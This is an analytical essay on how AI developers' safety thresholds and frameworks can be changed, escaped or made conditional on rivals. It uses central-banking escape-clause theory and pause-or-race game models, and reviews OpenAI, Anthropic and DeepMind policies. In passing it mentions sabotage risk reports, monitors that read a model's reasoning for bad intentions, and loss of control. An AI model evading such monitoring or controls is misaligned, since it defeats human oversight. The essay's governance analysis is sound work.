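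In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not raise its rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%, which it forecast would take about three years. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance. The bank's rate-setting committee would judge two of them: a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, and a loss of confidence in the inflation target. A separate committee would judge the third, a threat to financial stability that regulators could not otherwise contain. By February 2014 unemployment was already 7.1%, and the bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgment about spare capacity. It did not raise its rate until November 2017.

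None of the three knockouts had occurred. Employers hired far more people than expected while output per worker stagnated, which made unemployment a poor guide to how soon inflation would rise. The knockouts did not cover this because a list of conditions can include only the surprises its writers anticipate.

AI thresholds can become hard to use in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that this precaution would not depend entirely on judging whether a model had crossed the threshold.

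OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, contains a modest version of this device. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A company could do the same for each threshold. The common limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in December 2026 are looser, because they would move as confidence in safety techniques improved, and confidence is difficult to check. But according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the leaders also suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one common yardstick. Outsiders could more easily check a limit stated in perplexity, although perplexity might not track dangerous abilities closely.

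### An exit with a price

An escape clause lets decision-makers depart from a rule in stated circumstances, usually with a penalty or after a set procedure. It can cover surprises that nobody could list beforehand. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard showed that a central bank can do better by following a simple rule in normal times and using discretion in extreme ones than by always doing either, provided it faces some penalty for abandoning the rule.

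The earlier inflation example can show why this penalty should be neither too small nor too large. Unemployment again equals 5% plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. This time, a slump comes one year in twenty and raises unemployment by 10 points (an invented figure, like the others). A government that always keeps inflation at zero has a loss of 12.5 in a normal year and 112.5 in a slump, or 17.5 on average. A government with full discretion has an average loss of 31.4, because people expect high inflation every year.

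Suppose the government keeps inflation at zero except in a slump, when it chooses whatever rate does least harm. People allow for the occasional slump, so expected inflation settles at 0.4%, and the average loss falls to 16.7. This works only if the government sticks to zero in normal years, when leaving zero would reduce its loss by about 7. In a slump, leaving zero reduces its loss by about 59, so the penalty for leaving has to be between 7 and 59. With a smaller penalty, the government would leave zero every year, and with a larger one it would stay at zero even in a slump.

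In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997), Maurice Obstfeld found that such clauses can lead a government to break its rule because people expect it to. In the example, suppose the penalty is 8 and people start to expect the government to break the rule every year. Expected inflation rises to 5.5%, so keeping actual inflation at zero would leave unemployment at 10.5% even in a normal year. Breaking the rule would now save the government about 28, so it accepts the penalty and breaks the rule.

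Only a penalty above 28 removes this danger. If the penalty also harms society, for example by disrupting markets, a penalty of 28 one year in twenty adds 1.4 to the average loss, which makes the rigid rule better. A penalty that falls only on the decision-makers, such as a lost bonus, avoids this problem. A developer could face the same danger if customers expect it to use its escape clause and therefore come to depend on the next release.

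In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does to set policy. The government can overrule her, but incurs a loss if it does. In the same example, suppose she gives inflation nine times as much weight as the government does, and that the loss from overruling her is 9.

If the government could never overrule the central banker, she would set inflation at a tenth of what unemployment would be with no inflation, or about 0.6% in a normal year and 1.6% in a slump. The average loss would be 17.3, slightly lower than with zero inflation, but she would do very little to relieve a slump.

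The government would like inflation to be half of that unemployment figure. Any other rate adds a loss equal to the square of the gap in percentage points. Overruling her adds a loss of 9, so the government tolerates a gap of up to 3 points. In a normal year it would like 2.9% and she sets 0.6%, so the gap is only 2.3 points and the government does not overrule her.

In a slump, the government would like 7.9% inflation and the central banker would still like 1.6%. If she insisted on 1.6%, the government would overrule her and set 7.9%. To prevent this, she sets 4.9%, which is 3 points below what the government wants and just high enough that it doesn't overrule her. People know that she gives way only in a slump, so expected inflation stays low, at 0.8%.

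| Arrangement | Inflation, normal year | Inflation, slump | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has full discretion | 5.3% | 10.3% | 31.4 |
| Zero inflation, no exceptions | 0% | 0% | 17.5 |
| Strict banker, no overruling | 0.6% | 1.6% | 17.3 |
| Zero inflation with an escape clause, before any penalty | 0% | 7.7% | 16.7 |
| Strict banker, overruling costs 9 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 16.7 |

Before penalties, the last two arrangements are about equally good. But under Lohmann's arrangement nobody ever incurs a penalty, because the threat of being overruled is enough to change what the banker does. Lohmann proves more generally that the best cost of overruling is above zero but finite, and that the banker should dislike inflation more than the government does while still giving some weight to other goals.

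An AI company could copy this by letting its head of safety block a release, and allowing the chief executive to overrule her only with a board vote and a public statement the same day. The head of safety would get her way in ordinary cases and give way when the argument for release was overwhelming. Outsiders should be careful about reading anything into a record without any overrulings, since it might mean that she is strong or that she always gives way early. (Real people also misjudge each other, so some overrulings would probably happen.)

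OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such veto. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. Leaders face few formal consequences for ignoring the group's advice, although employees can ask for a summary of it and might notice if it was ignored.

An escape clause also tempts people to exaggerate, because the person who wants to use it often knows most about whether the emergency is real. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) takes the biased but well-informed decision-maker from the theory of caps and adds a costly audit of what she knows. If the audit is cheap enough, the best scheme is a threshold with an escape clause. She chooses freely up to the threshold. To go beyond it, she can request an audit, and if the audit confirms the need, she can do what the facts justify.

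She can use the clause only when the threshold is far from the right action. If the harm from holding her to the threshold were the square of that gap, and an audit cost 9, audits would be worthwhile only for gaps of more than 3. When audits are expensive, it can be better to audit only intermediate requests, but this requires the authority to stick to decisions it knows are inefficient. If it cannot commit to that, the threshold with an audited exit is again the best scheme.

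For a developer, the audit could be an independent check of the evidence for raising a threshold, before the change takes effect. Frequent small adjustments would not justify the expense, which is another reason to forbid them. The developer could abuse the clause by choosing a friendly auditor. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, reduces this risk for external reviews of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors, can ask for such a review and must approve the reviewers. The summary of version 3.2 mentions no similar check on changes to the policy.

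### Review dates and expiry dates

A promise to review the rules on a fixed date is easy to make, because the company's own staff can usually carry out the review at little cost. OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Version 2 appeared in April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026, but if a review changes nothing, the public won't know it happened unless the company reports it. A year is also a long time in this field. In 2026, OpenAI went from its first model rated High for cyberattacks to its first one rated Critical in about seven months.

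Tying the review to an event can bring it forward when models improve quickly. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, added a general commitment to re-evaluate the company's thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. However, this brings the review forward only if the company has admitted that it needs the new safeguards.

Exceptions can weaken a review date. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models frequently could often say that it has such a plan. Missed dates also create pressure to relax the schedule. In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It reasonably explained that the delay had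 improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work, but the three-day overrun still led it to double the interval to six months.

An expiry date goes further than a review, because the promise lapses on a stated day unless the company renews it. This suits a hold commitment, since a company that refuses to promise that a threshold will never move might still agree to leave it alone for twelve months. Observers would then know what the company had promised and for how long. Legislatures use similar "sunset clauses" for laws they are unsure about.

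When a promise to hold a threshold expires, the rule that applies next matters more than the expiry date. If the threshold disappears, the company can escape it by doing nothing. If a stricter default replaces it, such as a ban on releasing anything more capable than the current model, the company has to publish a new threshold before it can release a more capable model. The company can still finish a model in November and wait for a promise that expires in December. To make that harder, it could renew the promise every three months to last twelve months from the renewal date, so that at least nine months always remain.

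### Giving notice

A notice period requires the company to announce a decision to change the rule and keep following the old rule until the period ends. This gives staff, customers and regulators time to object or prepare. A long enough notice period also prevents the company from raising the threshold to release a particular model on schedule. Suppose the company learns four months before a planned release that the model will reach the threshold. A one-month notice period would let it raise the threshold in time, but a six-month period would force it to delay the release by two months, and the reason would be obvious. The notice period should therefore be longer than the usual time between the first warning about a model and its release.

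Advance notice of a rule change is sometimes impossible, as it was when the Swiss National Bank ended its exchange-rate floor. In September 2011, the bank set a floor of 1.20 francs to the euro because the strong franc was hurting exporters, and said it would buy unlimited foreign currency to defend it. It abandoned the floor without warning on 15 January 2015, three days after its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said publicly that the floor would remain a cornerstone of policy. The euro fell to roughly one franc that day, some currency brokers failed, and the bank reported a loss of 23 billion francs for the year.

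The bank could hardly have given a month's notice, because traders would have immediately bought francs at the old price, and the bank would have had to sell enormous quantities until the floor ended. But when an institution has to deny until the last minute that it plans to abandon a promise, people will find its next promise hard to believe. They will also trust the bank's denials less.

An AI company that wants to raise a threshold has no good reason to do so without notice, because nobody can make a quick fortune from knowing six months ahead that it will go up. The company has a better argument for speed if the old threshold is keeping defenders from getting a tool they urgently need, but an audited escape clause can deal with that case. A stricter threshold, by contrast, should take effect at once, because notice would give the company time to rush out a model under the old rule.

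### Reasons, and the direction of a change

The companies rely most heavily on publishing their reasons. A company initiates and decides on the change itself, then explains it, usually with a changelog listing the differences from the last version. Publishing reasons is useful even if readers cannot check every claim, because staff and rivals may notice that a stated reason is false, and a company that gives a different reason each time will look evasive. However, explaining a change is easy for a company that has a good reason and not much harder for a company that can invent one.

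In the changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it had removed the risk levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. But the 2023 version had allowed release only if a model's risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and Fortune (2025) treated the loss of that limit as a major change. OpenAI replaced it with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model.

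OpenAI also explained that re-running capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on had been a flawed way to judge the safeguards. That is a good reason to change the method, but the change replaced a score with a judgment. Fortune reported that experts disagreed about the update and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the new structure more sensible and its treatment of internal use much better, but complained that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

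Observers worry about loosening, so a framework could make tightening easier. The head of safety might be able to lower a threshold alone on the same day, while raising it would need a board vote, an outside check and six months' notice. Such a rule can backfire by discouraging the company from tightening. Suppose a stricter threshold has an even chance of preventing harm worth 3 units, and otherwise only wastes effort. If the company can reverse a mistake quickly, the waste is 1 unit and the change is worth 1 on average (half of 3 minus half of 1). If reversing it takes years and the waste is 5 units, the same change is worth −1, and the company will leave the threshold where it is. It may also choose a lax initial threshold. Loosening should therefore be slow and awkward, but not practically impossible.

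Deciding which changes count as loosening is harder. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic described the revision as minor. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the scope of ASL-3 security. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

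A clarification can have the same effect. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI research at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 explained that it meant doubling the progress in AI capabilities as a whole. A company could easily do the first without the second, because progress also depends on chips and experiments. For anyone who had read the definition the first way, the clarification raised the threshold. Anthropic said that it did not significantly alter the policy, which is correct under Anthropic's own reading of version 3.0.

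To settle such arguments, the company could apply the old and new texts to its last five models and the one it is training, and publish the restrictions each model would face under both. If any model faced fewer restrictions under the new text, the change would count as loosening, whatever the company called it.

### The companies' own amendment terms

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the most detailed of these procedures, in its change-management section. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and several named officers can propose changes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates the document needs to stay adequate. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days of the update, the same period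 California law allows. It also reviews the whole framework at least every twelve months, taking account of incidents elsewhere in the industry and changes in the law, model capabilities and safeguards.

Under the heading "Update and approval process", the two boards receive material updates "for oversight", but nothing states that either has to approve them. "Material" is not defined, so whoever runs the process presumably decides which changes are explained to the boards and the public. OpenAI has 30 days after an update to give its reasons, so the clause would allow it to change a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The same procedure applies whether a change makes the rules stricter or looser. OpenAI warns that its levels for harmful manipulation, and most of those for loss of control over a model, may change substantially, which implies that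 the rest should be more stable.

The Preparedness Framework is easier to change than the governance framework. Proposed changes go through the same process as release decisions, and the update clause sets no deadline for publishing reasons. OpenAI says the governance framework meets the legal baseline, and it uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Its voluntary promises are therefore in the document with the weaker amendment rules.

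Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set firmer terms for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also had to publish each new version before it took effect, but there was no minimum notice period. With version 3.1, the company promised to log all further changes on its website and in the policy. It has also published a redline, a copy with every change marked, for most versions since 2.2.

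By July 2026, Anthropic listed eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Version 2.0 came after thirteen months, but versions 3.0 to 3.3 all took effect within about three months, between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Version 3.3, the latest, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to work out from the redline whether the threshold went up or down, because the summary omits this. Frequent small corrections improve accuracy, but they make it hard to call any of these thresholds a commitment to hold.

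Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind will update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has been seriously undermined. The company makes both assessments itself and may then change its thresholds, tests or safeguards. Letting evidence of non-compliance start a review is useful, but a company that has failed to follow a rule may find it easier to relax the rule than to change its behaviour.

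In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In Campbell and colleagues' terms this was Delphic, a forecast of what OpenAI would do, and it was wrong. When Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, most of the document still dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing text.

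The advantage of this order was that OpenAI judged Astra by a definition it had written long before the model existed, without first adjusting it to fit. But OpenAI also had to work out much of what Critical safeguards should be while it already had such a model. It tightened its practice first and put off revising the text. For example, it began to require monitoring that it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That was the right order for an urgent precaution, but a company can quietly drop a rule that isn't in the text.

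OpenAI gave no date for the new text, although it said that it intended to involve outside organisations. Constantin pointed out that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with guidelines for the structured safety arguments it wanted before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said that it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI described its new safety reviews but did not present them as a new Preparedness Framework. Version 2 therefore seems still to have been in force at the start of December 2026. That version also lets OpenAI start the process of lowering its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

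## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause lets a developer out of its promise depending on what other developers do. Developers write such clauses because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff while the dangerous ability still reaches the public through a rival's model. Outsiders know this, so they have little reason to believe a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

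### When pausing alone makes sense

Suppose two developers each have a model that has met the trigger in their own framework, and each must decide whether to pause or proceed. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Proceed | 4 − h | 1 |

Here h is the harm a developer expects to suffer itself if it proceeds alone, such as lawsuits, lost customers or its share of a catastrophe.

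If h is below 1, proceeding is better whatever the rival does, because 4 − h is more than 3 if the rival pauses and 1 is more than 0 if the rival proceeds. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

If h is above 1, a developer whose rival pauses does best by pausing too. Mutual pausing is then stable, but so is mutual proceeding, since neither wants to be the only one to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer is willing to pause, but only if it is confident enough in the other. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q and proceeding is worth q(4 − h) + (1 − q), so pausing is better when

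q > 1/h

A developer has to be 80% sure of its rival when h is 1.25, 50% sure when h is 2, and 25% sure when h is 4.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has in effect argued that h is already high. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Consumers may indeed reject an assistant that deletes their files. But h includes only the developer's own losses, which cannot exceed everything the company has, however many people its model hurts.

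Suppose one developer makes an enforceable promise to pause whatever its rival does. A rival with h above 1 will also pause, and both will get 3, but a rival with h below 1 will proceed, and the promiser will get 0. Without enforcement, a promiser that sees its rival proceed can get 1 by breaking its promise, so nobody should expect it to keep pausing. But a rival with h above 1 will still pause as long as it believes the promiser will match its pause, and a promiser whose own h is above 1 wants to match it.

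A promise to pause only as long as the rival does therefore drops the part that is hardest to believe. It also reduces the risk of being left behind. If the promiser notices that the rival is proceeding and can resume early enough to get a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0, then with h at 2 it needs to be only 17% sure that the rival will pause, down from 50%.

The condition can make pausing stable even when h is below 1. Suppose that payoffs build up evenly over the pause, and that if one developer secretly proceeds, its rival finds out after a share s of that period and resumes. Cheating is then worth s(4 − h) + (1 − s), which is less than 3 if s is below 2/(3 − h). Even a developer that expects to bear no harm (h = 0) does better by pausing, as long as its rival would catch it in the first two thirds of the period. This assumes that the rival can catch up afterwards. If a lead of a few weeks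 decides who dominates the market, the rival would resume too late for the threat to deter cheating.

Conditional promises can also collapse by mistake. Suppose two developers check on each other once a month, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the other has resumed. Over six months they make twelve checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A developer can lower that risk by demanding better evidence before it reacts, but it will then take longer to notice real cheating.

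### Doubt about the harm and about the rival

A developer doesn't know h, but it has test results and an estimate of how likely its model is to cause a disaster, and only the average value of h matters in this game. If a disaster would reduce the developer's payoff by 16 units, a 5% chance of one makes h equal to 0.8, and a 10% chance makes it 1.6. A developer with the lower estimate will proceed whatever its rival does, while one with the higher estimate will pause if it trusts its rival enough. Conflicting test results can easily be consistent with both estimates.

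A developer's beliefs about its rival matter just as much. Suppose both developers have an h of 2, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other's h is below 1. Each then sees at most a 40% chance that the other will pause, but needs at least 50% to pause itself, so both proceed. Both would have been better off if both had paused, and nothing about their models prevented this. Both also proceed if only one has this doubt and the other knows about it, because the other will expect its rival to proceed.

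Doubt of this kind can spread until nobody pauses. Suppose h is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3, and each developer knows only its own h. Two thirds of developers have an h above 1. If all of those paused, a developer would have a two-thirds chance of facing a rival that pauses, so pausing would be worthwhile only if its own h were above 1.5. Half of developers have an h that high, and if only they pause, the minimum h that makes pausing worthwhile rises to 2. Then only a third would pause, and the minimum rises to 3, which no developer exceeds. If h instead ranges from 0 to 5, the same reasoning stops at a minimum of about 1.4, and 72% of developers can pause, though it is also stable for all developers to proceed.

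A developer can help by publishing evidence that its own model is dangerous, since rivals will think its h is higher and expect it to pause. But when h is below 3, even a developer that intends to proceed gains if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Rivals who suspect this will want evidence they can check.

### A race in which nobody can pause

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

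If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, then reducing precaution by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. Against this, the team adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. Precaution therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises with µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

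A team that knows only its own ability takes less care when that ability is low. If all teams know each other's abilities, the leading team's level of care depends on its lead over the runner-up, and it takes very little care when the race is close. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
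|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Each cell has a single predicted outcome, so the teams cannot reach a safer stable outcome by trusting each other, whereas the developers in the two-developer game can when h is above 1. Whether reassurance between rivals helps much by itself therefore depends on which model is closer to the truth. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams with better relations might agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but their model includes no way to make or enforce such an agreement.

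The race model's result about information complicates conditional promises, which work only if developers can see what their rivals are doing, such as whether they have stopped training and which safeguards they are running. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about ability, meaning who is ahead and by how much. An outside assessor could in principle report on rivals' conduct without revealing their ability. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer cannot tell whether a rival's model has met a trigger without learning something about how good that model is.

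### The clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's clause appears under "Marginal risk" in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's public summary of the clause, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival's release, but the framework also covers systems that a rival has developed and not released, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

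The same framework also lets competitors affect OpenAI's decisions in a second way, with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A careless rival could therefore influence that decision without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause or announcing anything.

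In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to some protections whatever its rivals do, including those it already uses against biological and chemical weapons. Appendix A adds stricter duties in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that reach the policy's threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. (Anthropic also promises a significant effort to copy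 a competitor's better safeguard at comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.)

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The full safeguards for the threshold | A lower set of protections promised unconditionally |
| Fact about rivals that changes it | One rival is careless | No rival is close, or all close rivals are careful |
| Effect | Safeguards may become weaker | Anthropic must delay until it meets a higher standard |
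| When evidence about rivals is missing | The stricter rule stays | Appendix A requires no delay |

The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation applies. Two developers might both prefer pausing to racing but know little about each other. If both have OpenAI's kind of clause, they keep their safeguards, whereas under Anthropic's kind neither has to wait, so both may proceed. OpenAI's arrangement is riskier for the developer when a rival is secretly careless, since the developer keeps taking precautions that the rival has skipped.

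Anthropic's appendix also leaves out what may be the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless rival. Requiring all close rivals to show strong safety measures is demanding. If there are four, and each is independently 80% likely to show them, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

Anthropic has the better procedure. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on an argument about rivals to justify going ahead. OpenAI's clause names no additional approver.

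Williams and Freund point out in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's earlier policies had competitor clauses too. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this to cases where any developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle. But many readers had taken them as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected that impression.

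### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune. The obvious objection is that one careless rival can lead every other developer to lower its safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival does little to prevent this. If the rival's safeguards prevent 20% of the harm its model could do, OpenAI could meet the condition with safeguards that prevent 21%.

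The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but it can fail when several developers reason the same way. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five other developers have similar models. Each of the five adds an independent risk of 0.1% with full safeguards, or 1% with weaker ones. A single developer that weakens its safeguards raises the total by less than one percentage point, which looks small beside the existing 10%, but if all five do so, the total rises from 10.4% to 14.4%. A developer could guard against this by calculating the total risk if every developer with the same excuse used it.

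Anthropic responds that if one developer pauses while others move ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI development moves, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but Anthropic considered it likely enough to prepare for. On this view, a promise that no company could realistically keep protects nobody, and it may do harm if governments or customers rely on it.

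Williams and Freund broadly accept this reply. They would rather a developer be honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it will not follow. They think that if Anthropic had kept the pause promise and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. But they also argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted more scrutiny under the old promise. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it.

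The reply is convincing about a rival that will proceed regardless, but less so about the assurance game, where a developer's announcement changes what its rivals expect. With h at 2, a rival will pause if it is 55% sure that Anthropic will, but not if it is 45% sure. A developer that announces it cannot pause alone may therefore lower its rivals' confidence enough that they proceed, and then cite their behaviour as proof that it was right. The reply also justifies having a condition without settling what the default should be. A clause that kept OpenAI's strict default and added Anthropic's requirement for approval by the board and trustees would address the worry about pausing alone while weakening the commitment less.

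### Promising together

If developers promise jointly, each can make its pause conditional on the others' from the start. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are told. The others then pause related work, and all of them resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett considered versions that rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and law.

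The scheme would change what a developer gains by reporting bad news. In the two-developer game, a developer that admits its model is dangerous and pauses alone gets 0, but it gets 3 if its report also stops the rival. A developer that has fallen behind would have a reason to report weak evidence of danger, because a general pause would stop the leader too. The developers would therefore have to agree on the tests beforehand.

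In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement did not commit any company to anything, but it is useful evidence of this pressure because the signatories know how their companies make decisions and were admitting something unflattering about them.

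OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more definite proposal in an essay the company published on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on a first limit for how capable models may become, measured in a way that works across companies. They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

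On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea in the post "People must remain in control of the future", which contains the common limits described earlier. They want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on "monitorability", which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They argue that shared standards would stop careful developers from falling behind competitors, and cite the competitive disadvantage caused by OpenAI's own pause in September. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

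That last commitment has few specifics. Sam Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS noted. Until somebody sets them, a developer can support the plan without giving anything up.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki's preferred measure is perplexity. A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, its developer runs it on a text it has not seen in training and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, and lower scores are better. For example, if a model assigns the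 correct token a probability of 80% in one place and 20% in another, its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is (0.22 + 1.61)/2, or about 0.92. Its perplexity is 2.5, which means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its scores for models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they were measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token, again assuming natural logarithms.

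| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The measure has several advantages as a trigger. It gives a single number, which leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "meaningfully help a novice". A developer can compute it before the later stages of training that teach the model to reason and use tools, when the model's full capabilities are still unknown. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve, and Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative for longer.

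He acknowledges its weaknesses, the most serious of which is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress between them came from the later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still built every reasoning model of that period.

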